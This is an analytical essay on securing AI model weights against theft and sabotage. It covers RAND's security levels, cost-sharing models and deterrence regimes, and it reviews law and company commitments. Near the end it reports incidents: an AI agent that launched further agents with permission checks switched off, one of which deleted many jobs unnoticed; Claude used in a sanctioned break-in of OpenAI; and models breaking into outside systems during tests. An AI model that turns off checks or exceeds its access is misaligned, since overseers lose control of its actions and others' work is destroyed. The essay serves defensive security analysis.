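# How far defences against AI model theft and sabotage overlap with ordinary security, and what a deterrence regime would add

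## The question, the attackers and the five security levels

Companies that develop advanced AI models need computer security for much the same reasons as banks and hospitals do. Criminals try to extort money from them, employees sometimes leak or steal, and outages drive customers away. AI developers also face a less common threat from foreign intelligence services, which have reasons to copy their models or stop them from building better ones. Defending against spies requires many measures that a company already needs against criminals, as well as some additional ones.

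This raises two questions. How far do defences against theft and sabotage by states overlap with the security that an AI company needs just to operate? And what further cost would follow if states began to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them? It is easy to overestimate the cost of defending against states by counting ordinary passwords and backups as national security spending, or to underestimate it by assuming that a company safe from criminals is nearly safe from a state.

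### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND identified the weights as the thing to protect, and much of the later work uses the report's terms.

The case for singling out the weights is largely economic. They are the product of all the computing power, data and know-how that go into training a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (how the weights fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a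 model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These are old prices for old models, but the reason to steal a model is that running a stolen one costs far less than training one.

A thief can also run a stolen copy on private machines, where nobody monitors the requests or enforces rules about use. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast stolen weights, which give "immediate, deployable capability", with stolen research ideas such as training methods, which are of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply them. The owner cannot take a copy back once it has spread. RAND pointed to past leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of the two, perhaps both, among the leading models of the day.

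### Theft and sabotage

When model weights are stolen, the owner still has them and may not notice the theft. Sabotage, by contrast, makes the owner lose time, money or a working model, whether or not the saboteur gets anything usable.

Security engineers sort such harms under three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a spy who copies the weights violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. An insider violates it by tampering with training data so that a long training run produces a worse model than it should. Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it, and hackers can prevent that by shutting down the data centre's cooling. The last two examples come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states might disable one another's AI projects. A missile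 would end availability too, but remote sabotage covers only what an attacker can do through computer networks.

RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. It acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but sets them aside. Reaching one of its higher security levels is therefore evidence that a company can resist theft but not, strictly speaking, that it can resist sabotage. Many measures help against both because they keep intruders out. But limiting how fast data can leave a building does little to stop someone from corrupting the data inside it.

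Some later documents cover more than theft. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets security measures against both the exfiltration of weights (copying them out of the company's systems) and their unauthorised modification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives. Its requirements for buildings still depend on the threat, so a defender worried only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys needs a different subset of them from one who is also worried about sabotage.

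### Five attackers and five levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND described five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matched each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker class | Typical examples | People | Duration | Budget | Matching level |
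|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | About 10 professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
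| OC4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | About 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

OC4 and OC5 are the state-level attackers. Their budgets count only what the attacker spends on the operation in question, so a figure such as $10 million for a hundred people over a year may look modest for a state. An intelligence service already has a stock of unpublished software flaws, can intercept communications and gives its staff legal cover. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by the market price of a break-in. If a flaw in a popular browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, a state that has already found one can use it again without spending that sum.

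The third class combines criminal gangs with insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge, who have far less money and skill than the gangs but already have inside access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it noted that the measures only partly overlap.

To define the levels, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from cracked passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins, and asked experts to rate how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Roughly speaking, they then put each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker could carry out the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 contains everything in SL1 to SL3, and a company that defends itself against an intelligence service must still enforce strong passwords. Some overlap between ordinary security and protection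 against states therefore follows from how RAND built the scale.

Only eight of the 38 attacks were beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for a state. This is weak evidence that the overlap is large, because the count doesn't include the cost of stopping each attack. Stopping those eight might well cost more than stopping the other 30.

The definitions become more hedged at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is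 an attempt to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, quantifies "likely". It places a company at a given level if the company has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal its weights in under two months. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from failures, but repetition still matters. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, spread over targets of every kind.

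The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and level definitions unchanged in 2026 and extended them from weights to research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary with the same resources, a thousand people and a billion dollars. But the classes measure human effort as RAND saw it in 2024, so they may understate what ten criminals with capable AI agents can do now.

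### What counts as routine

Routine security is the protection an AI company needs for ordinary business, and past attacks on other organisations show roughly what it includes. The WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims out of their files and demanded payment, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, which destroyed data, cost its victims more than $10 billion. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware had earned $5.9 million by 2018 by exploiting software flaws that others had identified years earlier and the victims had never fixed. These attacks had nothing to do with AI, and any firm with computers has to install updates promptly, keep backups, require a second proof of identity at login, filter its email and have somebody on call when things break. All these measures appear in RAND's SL1 or SL2.

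The top two levels include measures that hardly any ordinary business would buy. SL4 requires protection against the simplest attacks that read data from a machine's stray electromagnetic signals, and SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

It is harder to say whether defences against insiders count as ordinary security. Dishonest employees are a routine business risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, yet it leaves them out of the threat model for that level. A company could therefore follow industry best practice thoroughly and still lack some of the security that ordinary business requires. The definitions of the levels also don't show where AI companies stand on the scale.

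### Two things called deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed, and because every state expects this, none tries. The rivals could begin with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, or even threats against things unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default between the AI superpowers because such projects are so easy to sabotage, but critics dispute that it is. They also want states to maintain MAIM deliberately, by making the steps of escalation clear to each other and agreeing not to fortify their largest data centres.

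People also speak of deterrence when a company makes its weights so hard to steal that nobody thinks an attempt worthwhile. This is usually called deterrence by denial, because the attacker gives up on an action that would probably fail. The name could also fit MAIM, since a bid for dominance that rivals will disable is likely to fail too. The two differ more clearly in who deters whom: under denial, the owner of the AI project deters the attacker with better defences, while under MAIM the would-be attacker deters the owner. MAIM's threat works only as long as the owner's defences are not good enough to defeat it.

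Security spending can therefore strengthen one kind of deterrence while weakening another. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this partly by classifying the protection of weights as nonproliferation, meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and reserving the word "deterrence" for the threat of sabotage between states. The two categories still overlap somewhat, because their example of an escalation ladder puts the theft of weights on the same rung as covert attacks that degrade a training run. A state that secures its weights against terrorists also removes one of the milder options a rival state might have used against it.

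## How to count the added cost of a defence that serves several purposes

Most security measures stop more than one kind of attacker. A team that watches a company's network may catch an extortion gang one month and a foreign intelligence service the next, and its salaries are the same either way. So the cost of defending against states depends on what you compare it with.

### Stand-alone, shared and incremental cost

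In an invented example, a monitoring team costs $10 million a year if it only has to catch criminals and $15 million if it only has to catch state spies, who leave fainter traces. A single team that does both costs $18 million.

The stand-alone cost of defending against states is then $15 million, which is what the company would pay if it had no other reason to monitor its network. The incremental cost is $8 million, which is the extra it would pay if it already had a team to defend against criminals. If it had defended against states first, adding defence against criminals would cost $3 million. Subtracting both increments from the $18 million total leaves a shared cost of $7 million, and arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which purpose it belongs to. An opponent of state-level defence could therefore correctly quote $15 million, and a supporter could correctly quote $8 million.

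The order in which purposes are counted matters more when there is a third. Water engineers have long faced this problem with shared reservoirs and pipelines. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives the example of three towns that can build separate waterworks or a joint one. Town B adds $4.2 million to the bill if it joins first, $3.8 million if it joins second and $2.6 million if it joins last. The average over every possible order, known as the Shapley value, is about $3.5 million. Young and colleagues compared seven ways of dividing such costs and concluded that none is best in every case. They did argue that nobody should pay more than their stand-alone cost, or less than what they add by joining last. Under that rule, the share of the monitoring team's cost assigned to defence against states could be anywhere between $8 million and $15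 million.

An AI company needs routine security to operate, whatever states do to each other, which is a good reason to count it first and treat defence against states as an addition. There is no comparable reason to count defence against theft before defence against sabotage, or either of them before the demands of a deterrence regime. Better background checks on staff, for example, might look expensive under whichever of these purposes is counted first and free under the others. The combined added cost of all the state-related purposes doesn't depend on their order, so it is a safer figure than the added cost of any one of them.

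### Three baselines

Even if routine security comes first, someone still has to decide what it includes. The baseline could be what companies do now, what the law and their own policies require, or what their interests would justify.

This choice can greatly change an official estimate. The US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is a rule that requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. Its first level covers 15 security requirements and its second covers 110. Earlier contract clauses already imposed all of these, so the department counted only the cost of checking and reporting, and left out the cost of putting the requirements in place, according to the proposed version of the rule quoted by DefenseScoop. The third level adds 24 requirements that no earlier rule had imposed, so the department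 did count the cost of meeting them, which it put at $21.1 million at the start and $4.12 million a year for each larger firm. The third-level assessment costs such a firm about $39,000. If an earlier clause had already imposed those 24 requirements, the official cost per firm would have been less than one percent as large, although the firms would have had the same work to do.

The department's estimates then left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements altogether. The department had released no cost estimate when it introduced them in 2017 either, according to *The Costs and Scope of CMMC 2.0*, an analysis by NDIA, a trade association of American defence contractors.

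A baseline of current practice avoids this, because it counts everything that a company still has to buy. It is the natural choice for someone drawing up next year's budget. Its weakness is that it counts the cost of past neglect as a cost of defending against states. A company that has put off its software updates for years will report a very high cost, much of it for overdue routine work.

The legal baseline excludes overdue work from the added cost but assumes that companies comply. It can also change overnight. If a legislature requires AI companies to defend against foreign intelligence services, the added cost of doing so drops to zero on paper, even though actual spending doesn't fall. A company's published commitment to a measure has the same effect.

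### What a company's interests would justify

The third baseline asks what a company would buy if it looked after its own interests sensibly, which takes a model to answer. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, supplied the standard one. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and S(z, v) the chance that it succeeds once the firm has spent z. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm's expected net benefit is

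[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

and the firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. In one of their examples L is $400,000 and any attack would succeed without new spending. The first $100,000 halves the chance of success, which saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would reduce the chance from a half to a third, but that saves only about $67,000, so the firm should stop at $100,000 and live with the remaining risk. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL.

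The model suits the question of added cost because z can stand for spending on top of measures already in place. But Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, and the theft of a leading AI model might well be catastrophic. They also did not model a single investment that protects several things at once, and such investments are what make overlap hard to count. The 37 percent figure is therefore a rough guide at best for AI companies.

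A company's own loss may also be the smaller part of the harm, since a thief could use a stolen AI model against other people. Gordon and other colleagues later extended the economic model to include this harm. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises their finding that counting harm to others raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of that expected harm. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million and outsiders $1 billion. The company's own loss then justifies spending at most about $37 million on security, while the combined loss justifies up to about $405 million. Much of the spending that looks to the company like a national security cost is therefore ordinary prudence for society as a whole.

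The attacker in Gordon and Loeb's model never reacts to the defences. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added one who does. Each attempt costs this attacker c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. Attacking stops being worthwhile once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when G is much larger than c. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of getting s that low the "Price of Deterrence", which in the terms used earlier is the cost of deterrence by denial.

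The effort required depends on the defender's starting vulnerability and the size of the prize. In one of the paper's illustrations, the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, so the defender has to bring s down to about 0.095. This takes 6.88 units of effort from a starting vulnerability of 0.75. The same formula gives 1.63 units from a starting vulnerability of 0.25, and about 74 units from 0.75 if the prize is ten times larger.

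Paying part of the price may at first make the attacker try harder. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender does best by paying the full price, paying less or spending nothing, depending on its starting vulnerability, and a small change in that vulnerability can change which choice is best. This makes the third baseline rather unstable, since two similar companies could have good reasons to buy very different amounts of security. In general, the defender should also spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends.

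### When deterring an attacker costs nothing extra

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, split the defender's work into finding flaws and repairing the damage, and they give the defender some of both at the outset. Their model is about attacks on AI systems already in use, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. For the theft of weights or the sabotage of a project it can only serve as an illustration, but it shows clearly how overlap depends on the attacker. It uses these symbols:

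- m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws before an attacker can use them. Its baseline value is m₀.
- μ is the rate at which the defender ends an attack that has succeeded, so that a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. Its baseline value is δ.
- κ is the cost of raising m by one unit, and η the cost of raising μ by one unit.
- v is now what a successful break-in earns the attacker per unit of time, r is the rate at which one unit of effort turns up a usable flaw, and c_A is the cost of that unit.
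- θ = vr/c_A combines these three into a measure of the attacker's motive.

The attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. An attacker who puts in a small amount of effort, a, wins the race with probability of about ra/m and then profits for an average time of 1/μ. The first bit of effort therefore earns vr/(mμ) and costs c_A per unit. This effort is not profitable if mμ is at least θ, and further effort earns less per unit.

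So if m₀δ ≥ θ, the defences already in place deny the attacker a profit, and deterrence costs nothing extra. Otherwise the defender has to raise one rate or both. When the cheapest solution raises both, the added cost is

2√(κηθ) − κm₀ − ηδ

The first term is the cost of building the whole defence from nothing, and the other two are the value of what the defender already has.

Suppose κ = η = 1, m₀ = 3 and δ = 2. If the existing capabilities also cost one unit each, the company has already spent 5 units.

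| Attacker's motive θ | Cheapest rates that deter (m, μ) | Total cost | Already spent | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Routine security covers the whole cost of deterring the first attacker, about 63 percent for the second and 25 percent for the third. From the second attacker (θ = 16) to the third (θ = 100), the total cost rises two and a half times but the added cost rises fivefold, because the contribution from routine security stays at 5. A state can have a high θ because it values the model more than a criminal does, searches more skilfully, or already owns the tools for the attack.

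In the same model, the added cost of the same finished defence against the same attacker depends on the baseline. Keep θ at 16, and suppose that the company's policy promises rates of 3 and 2, while its real rates are 2 and 1. The added cost is then 3 measured from the policy and 5 measured from practice. The third baseline, the defence the company would choose for its own sake, depends on how much a break-in costs it per unit of time. If that loss is 32 or more, the company would pay for full deterrence anyway, so the added cost is zero. If the loss is 20, a company that starts from the promised rates would raise its repair rate to about 3.5 and accept about a one-in-five chance of a break-in. Full deterrence would then cost another 1.5.

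The model fits the theft of weights less well than it fits sabotage, because a company can often end the damage from sabotage by restoring a clean copy, whereas a thief keeps the weights. If money could not raise the repair rate above 2, all the extra protection would have to come from finding flaws. Deterrence would then cost an extra 5 at θ = 16 and an extra 47 at θ = 100, and the overlap would shrink much faster.

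Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative. Their model also leaves out some costs, such as slower research, that could matter more to an AI company than those it includes. κ and η cover what the defender buys, but they don't cover the delay to results if researchers have to wait for approvals or work on an isolated network.

The model also assumes that the defender can buy security in small amounts, but some projects, such as an air gap, have to be built whole. If a company's routine needs already justify the whole project, defending against states adds no cost. Otherwise, the threat from states has to justify the entire expense. Gordon and Loeb recognised a version of this problem, noting that the firm in their model would invest nothing if the fixed cost were large enough.

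Finally, the defender in the model knows θ when it chooses its rates, and it gets those rates at once. A secure data centre takes a long time to build, so a company has to commit before it knows how much a foreign state will want its models. If it prepares for an attacker with θ = 16 and then meets one with θ = 100, it may not be able to buy the missing 12 units in time at any price.

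## The security AI companies already need, and how much of it they have

An AI company understands its ordinary reasons to buy security fairly well, even though it cannot know how badly a foreign state will want its models. Customers ask for security, laws require some of it, criminals exploit weak defences, and outages reduce sales.

### What drives routine security

| Driver | What the company must achieve | Controls that follow |
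|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts and audits | Proof that customers' data is safe | Access limits, encryption, activity logs, a tested plan for break-ins, checks on suppliers |
| Privacy duties | Protection of personal data, prompt notice of a breach | Encryption, deletion of old data, records of who read what |
| Ransomware | Keeping extortionists out, recovering without paying | Prompt updates, a second proof of identity at login, separated networks, offline backups |
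| Trade secrets | Reasonable efforts to keep valuable knowledge secret | Need-to-know access, confidentiality agreements, download logs, closing leavers' accounts |
| Uptime | Service that survives faults, floods of traffic and mistakes | Spare capacity in several places, gradual release of changes, on-call staff, recovery drills |
| Government customers | Official approval before agencies use the service | A prescribed list of controls, regular scans for flaws, outside assessment, staff vetting for classified work |

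Business customers usually rely on an auditor's report instead of inspecting a supplier's computers. In the United States, the auditor often follows SOC 2, a set of criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Suppliers have to meet further rules to serve some customers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how American industries enforce security, describes several of these rules. A company that handles patient records for hospitals falls under the health privacy law HIPAA. One that processes card payments has to meet the 12 requirements of the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. A cloud service for federal agencies needs approval from a programme called FedRAMP, which sets stricter rules for more sensitive uses and can withdraw its approval if the provider falls behind.

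Most of these pressures push companies to protect something other than model weights. An auditor acting for customers, for example, checks whether the customers' data is safe, and that data doesn't include the weights. Only trade secret protection concerns the weights directly, and its standard is modest. American law protects a secret if the owner took "reasonable measures" to guard it, which a company can do without being able to stop a spy. Much of the security built for other reasons still helps protect the weights, because many controls cover the whole company. A hardware login key that keeps a thief out of customer files also helps keep the thief out of the servers that hold the weights.

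Keeping an AI service reliable can put a model's weights at greater risk, because the company runs copies of the model in many data centres, some rented from other firms, and every copy is another target. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of the same name. Most routine needs reduce the added cost of defending weights, but reliability probably increases it.

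### What the law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to prevent anyone inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or specify which attackers to defend against, so a company can comply with a framework that doesn't address attacks by foreign states. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since the state can penalise them for breaking their published commitments.

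SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A company might therefore not have to report a theft until someone was hurt. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested treating the exfiltration of a covered model's weights as an incident in itself, along with deliberate and malicious tampering with them.

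New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as a first for a state law. If auditors check a company against its own framework, they can find out whether it has the security it claims, but not whether that security is adequate.

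The European Union comes closest to specifying which attackers AI companies should stop. Its AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that house them. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which asks them to list the attackers their security should stop. The list has to include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Each company decides which other attackers to include, given how capable its models are. The required minimum resembles RAND's third class of attacker, the one that SL3 should stop.

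None of these four texts requires SL4, so almost the whole cost of defending against foreign states is still additional to what the law requires.

### What the companies promise

The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's first policy, in 2023, under which Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability thresholds, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Some of these safeguards were against the theft of weights. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the whole industry should do from the company's own safety roadmap. It also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

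In the August risk report, Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections should stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine several "zero-days", meaning software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It makes no promise to stop attackers it puts out of scope, but it may still make their work harder.

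Anthropic's ASL-3 appears to be narrower than RAND's SL3, though the names are easy to confuse. The attackers SL3 is meant to stop include a disgruntled employee with inside access, whereas ASL-3 excludes some insiders. Unless those insiders are all more skilled than the employee RAND describes, Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. Part of the missing protection would be ordinary security, because dishonest employees threaten any business.

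Anthropic also listed ten controls that protect its weights. Most of them, such as hardware login keys, separated networks, approved devices and central monitoring, would also suit a bank. Two look more specific to weights: a cap on how fast data can leave, and a rule that two people must approve access. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers can't tell which six. So the list is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks it needs than of how well each control works.

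Other developers' promises are hard to compare with these because, as Mitch and colleagues found, the companies differ in how they measure a model's abilities, when they add security and which controls they choose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft between them drew on at least six sets of standards, including RAND's 2024 report, SOC 2 and the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Google tightened its security when it judged that a version of Gemini was getting close to being useful for damaging cyberattacks. Some developers have disclosed less, or doubted that the danger calls for such measures. Mitch and colleagues quote Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

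### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

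Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair complaint about their precision, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because outsiders can't see a company's secret defences or its secret weaknesses. The objection also doesn't undermine the main finding about states. As Faisal points out, Anthropic had itself written in August that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The remaining dispute is over whether the company has finished defending itself against criminals and insiders.

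Earlier assessments of the companies' security were similar or less favourable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, had put the leading companies at roughly SL3. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and found some of the protection against espionage very poor (The Washington Times, 2024). Gladstone didn't use RAND's scale, so we can't tell from its findings how much the companies have improved since.

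A rating just below SL3 also doesn't show how much work is left, because the company might have forgotten one cheap control or might still need several expensive ones. Recent incidents give a better idea of what goes wrong.

In one case, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and saw no customer data. A company's auditors routinely examine its suppliers' access, whether or not those suppliers work on AI.

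In another failure on the same platforms, filters meant to block dangerous questions about biology were off for about 50,000 contract workers from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The missing log is more relevant here, because a company that took eleven months to notice that a safety log had stopped may also be slow to notice a spy.

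A third incident was an accident. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, so the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of sensitive machines. Good protection against such accidents would also help against deliberate sabotage.

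A hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into the company (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). It shows that a small team could get in, but also that one routine control, inviting outsiders to look for flaws, worked.

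None of this is a known theft of weights by a state. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted in 2024 started with people who had been allowed to use the models. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that states have failed or haven't tried, because a theft can go unnoticed.

There is better evidence that foreign companies want what the models can do. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said that AI companies based in China were "distilling" American models, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the method. Distillation copies no weights, so its use doesn't show that companies have failed to protect their weights. But Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as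 developers close such routes. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, this would raise the attacker's motive, θ, while the company's existing defences stayed the same.

### Which gaps are routine

SL3 is a reasonable estimate of the protection against theft a leading AI company needs for ordinary business, because the attackers SL3 should stop would threaten the company even if foreign governments left it alone. The estimate doesn't cover outages, so a company could reach SL3 and still be unable to restore service quickly after an accident.

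If the December assessments are right, both companies have most, but not all, of the routine security they need against theft. Measuring the cost of defence against states from current practice would wrongly include the overdue work of filling those gaps. For example, a company that finally puts all its suppliers' access under proper control while preparing for foreign spies is buying something its customers already needed. The cost of stopping a state with a stock of zero-days does belong to defence against states, because no driver in the table above usually calls for that level of protection.

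### Whether companies will buy the rest anyway

One could argue that AI companies will close the security gap on their own. A model that was very expensive to train is worth protecting, the leading developers have the money and experts to protect it, and several published security commitments before any law required them to. If that is enough, governments need not require anything, and the cost of closing the gap is an ordinary business expense.

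The study by Mitch and colleagues casts doubt on this. They looked at American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security. In some industries this belief followed repeated failures. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without power, electricity companies created a voluntary reliability scheme, but some didn't fully follow its standards. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

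For chemical plants, the reason was the harm an attack could do to others. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and a plant's owner would bear only part of the damage from a release. The theft of a dangerous AI model is fairly similar. AI also resembles the electricity case. If several companies hold similarly capable models, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security, so the others' spending protects the public less than it should.

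Payment cards are a partial exception. After widespread fraud, the card industry wrote its own binding standard without waiting for the government. But fraud cost the industry money directly and often. A stolen AI model might mostly harm outsiders, and perhaps only once, so AI companies have less reason to do the same.

The study is limited evidence. It reports what regulators believed but doesn't measure what firms would have done without regulation. It also covers industries that already have security regimes, where we are unlikely to find examples of the market providing enough security by itself. Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, and couldn't tell which approach works best. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

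The cases also show that organisations can be less secure than the rules require. Some of the scanning tools that check merchants against the card standard missed known flaws, and firms with serious weaknesses received certificates. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose sharply. When FedRAMP was slow to approve cloud services, some agencies used unapproved ones. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company has the security it needs, but it can't replace a test of the company's controls.

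Competition gives AI companies a further reason to hold back on security. Security can slow research, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't. Former employees of leading developers have said this pressure led to a lax attitude to security. A common standard would help, because a company loses less ground if its rivals have to slow down too, although it might not bind foreign rivals. Mitch and colleagues sketch four approaches. They expect mandatory government standards to offer the best chance of stopping state attackers but also to burden the industry most, and self-regulation to provide the least security.

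The December ratings are consistent with the view that companies buy only some of this security when left to the market. The two companies have paid for most of the defences against criminals, who can hurt them directly, but have not reached the levels meant for states, where more of the harm would fall on others. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that they should be required to do more. Technical difficulty may also be a reason, since RAND doubted in 2024 that anyone could yet reach SL5, but it can't explain the routine gaps, most of which other industries already know how to close.

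Government contracts could give AI companies a commercial reason to go beyond SL3. An agency that wants to use a model for sensitive work can make protection against foreign spies a condition of the contract, as the Defense Department already does for classified information. For a company that wants the contract, part of what now looks like an added cost would then become routine.

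## How capable AI raises the security that routine operation requires

Capable AI may make some defences against states routine, even for a company with no government customers. Criminals can use it to do things that only intelligence services could once do. Developers also have to contain their own models, several of which broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026. If a company needs stronger security for these reasons anyway, defending against states adds less to its costs.

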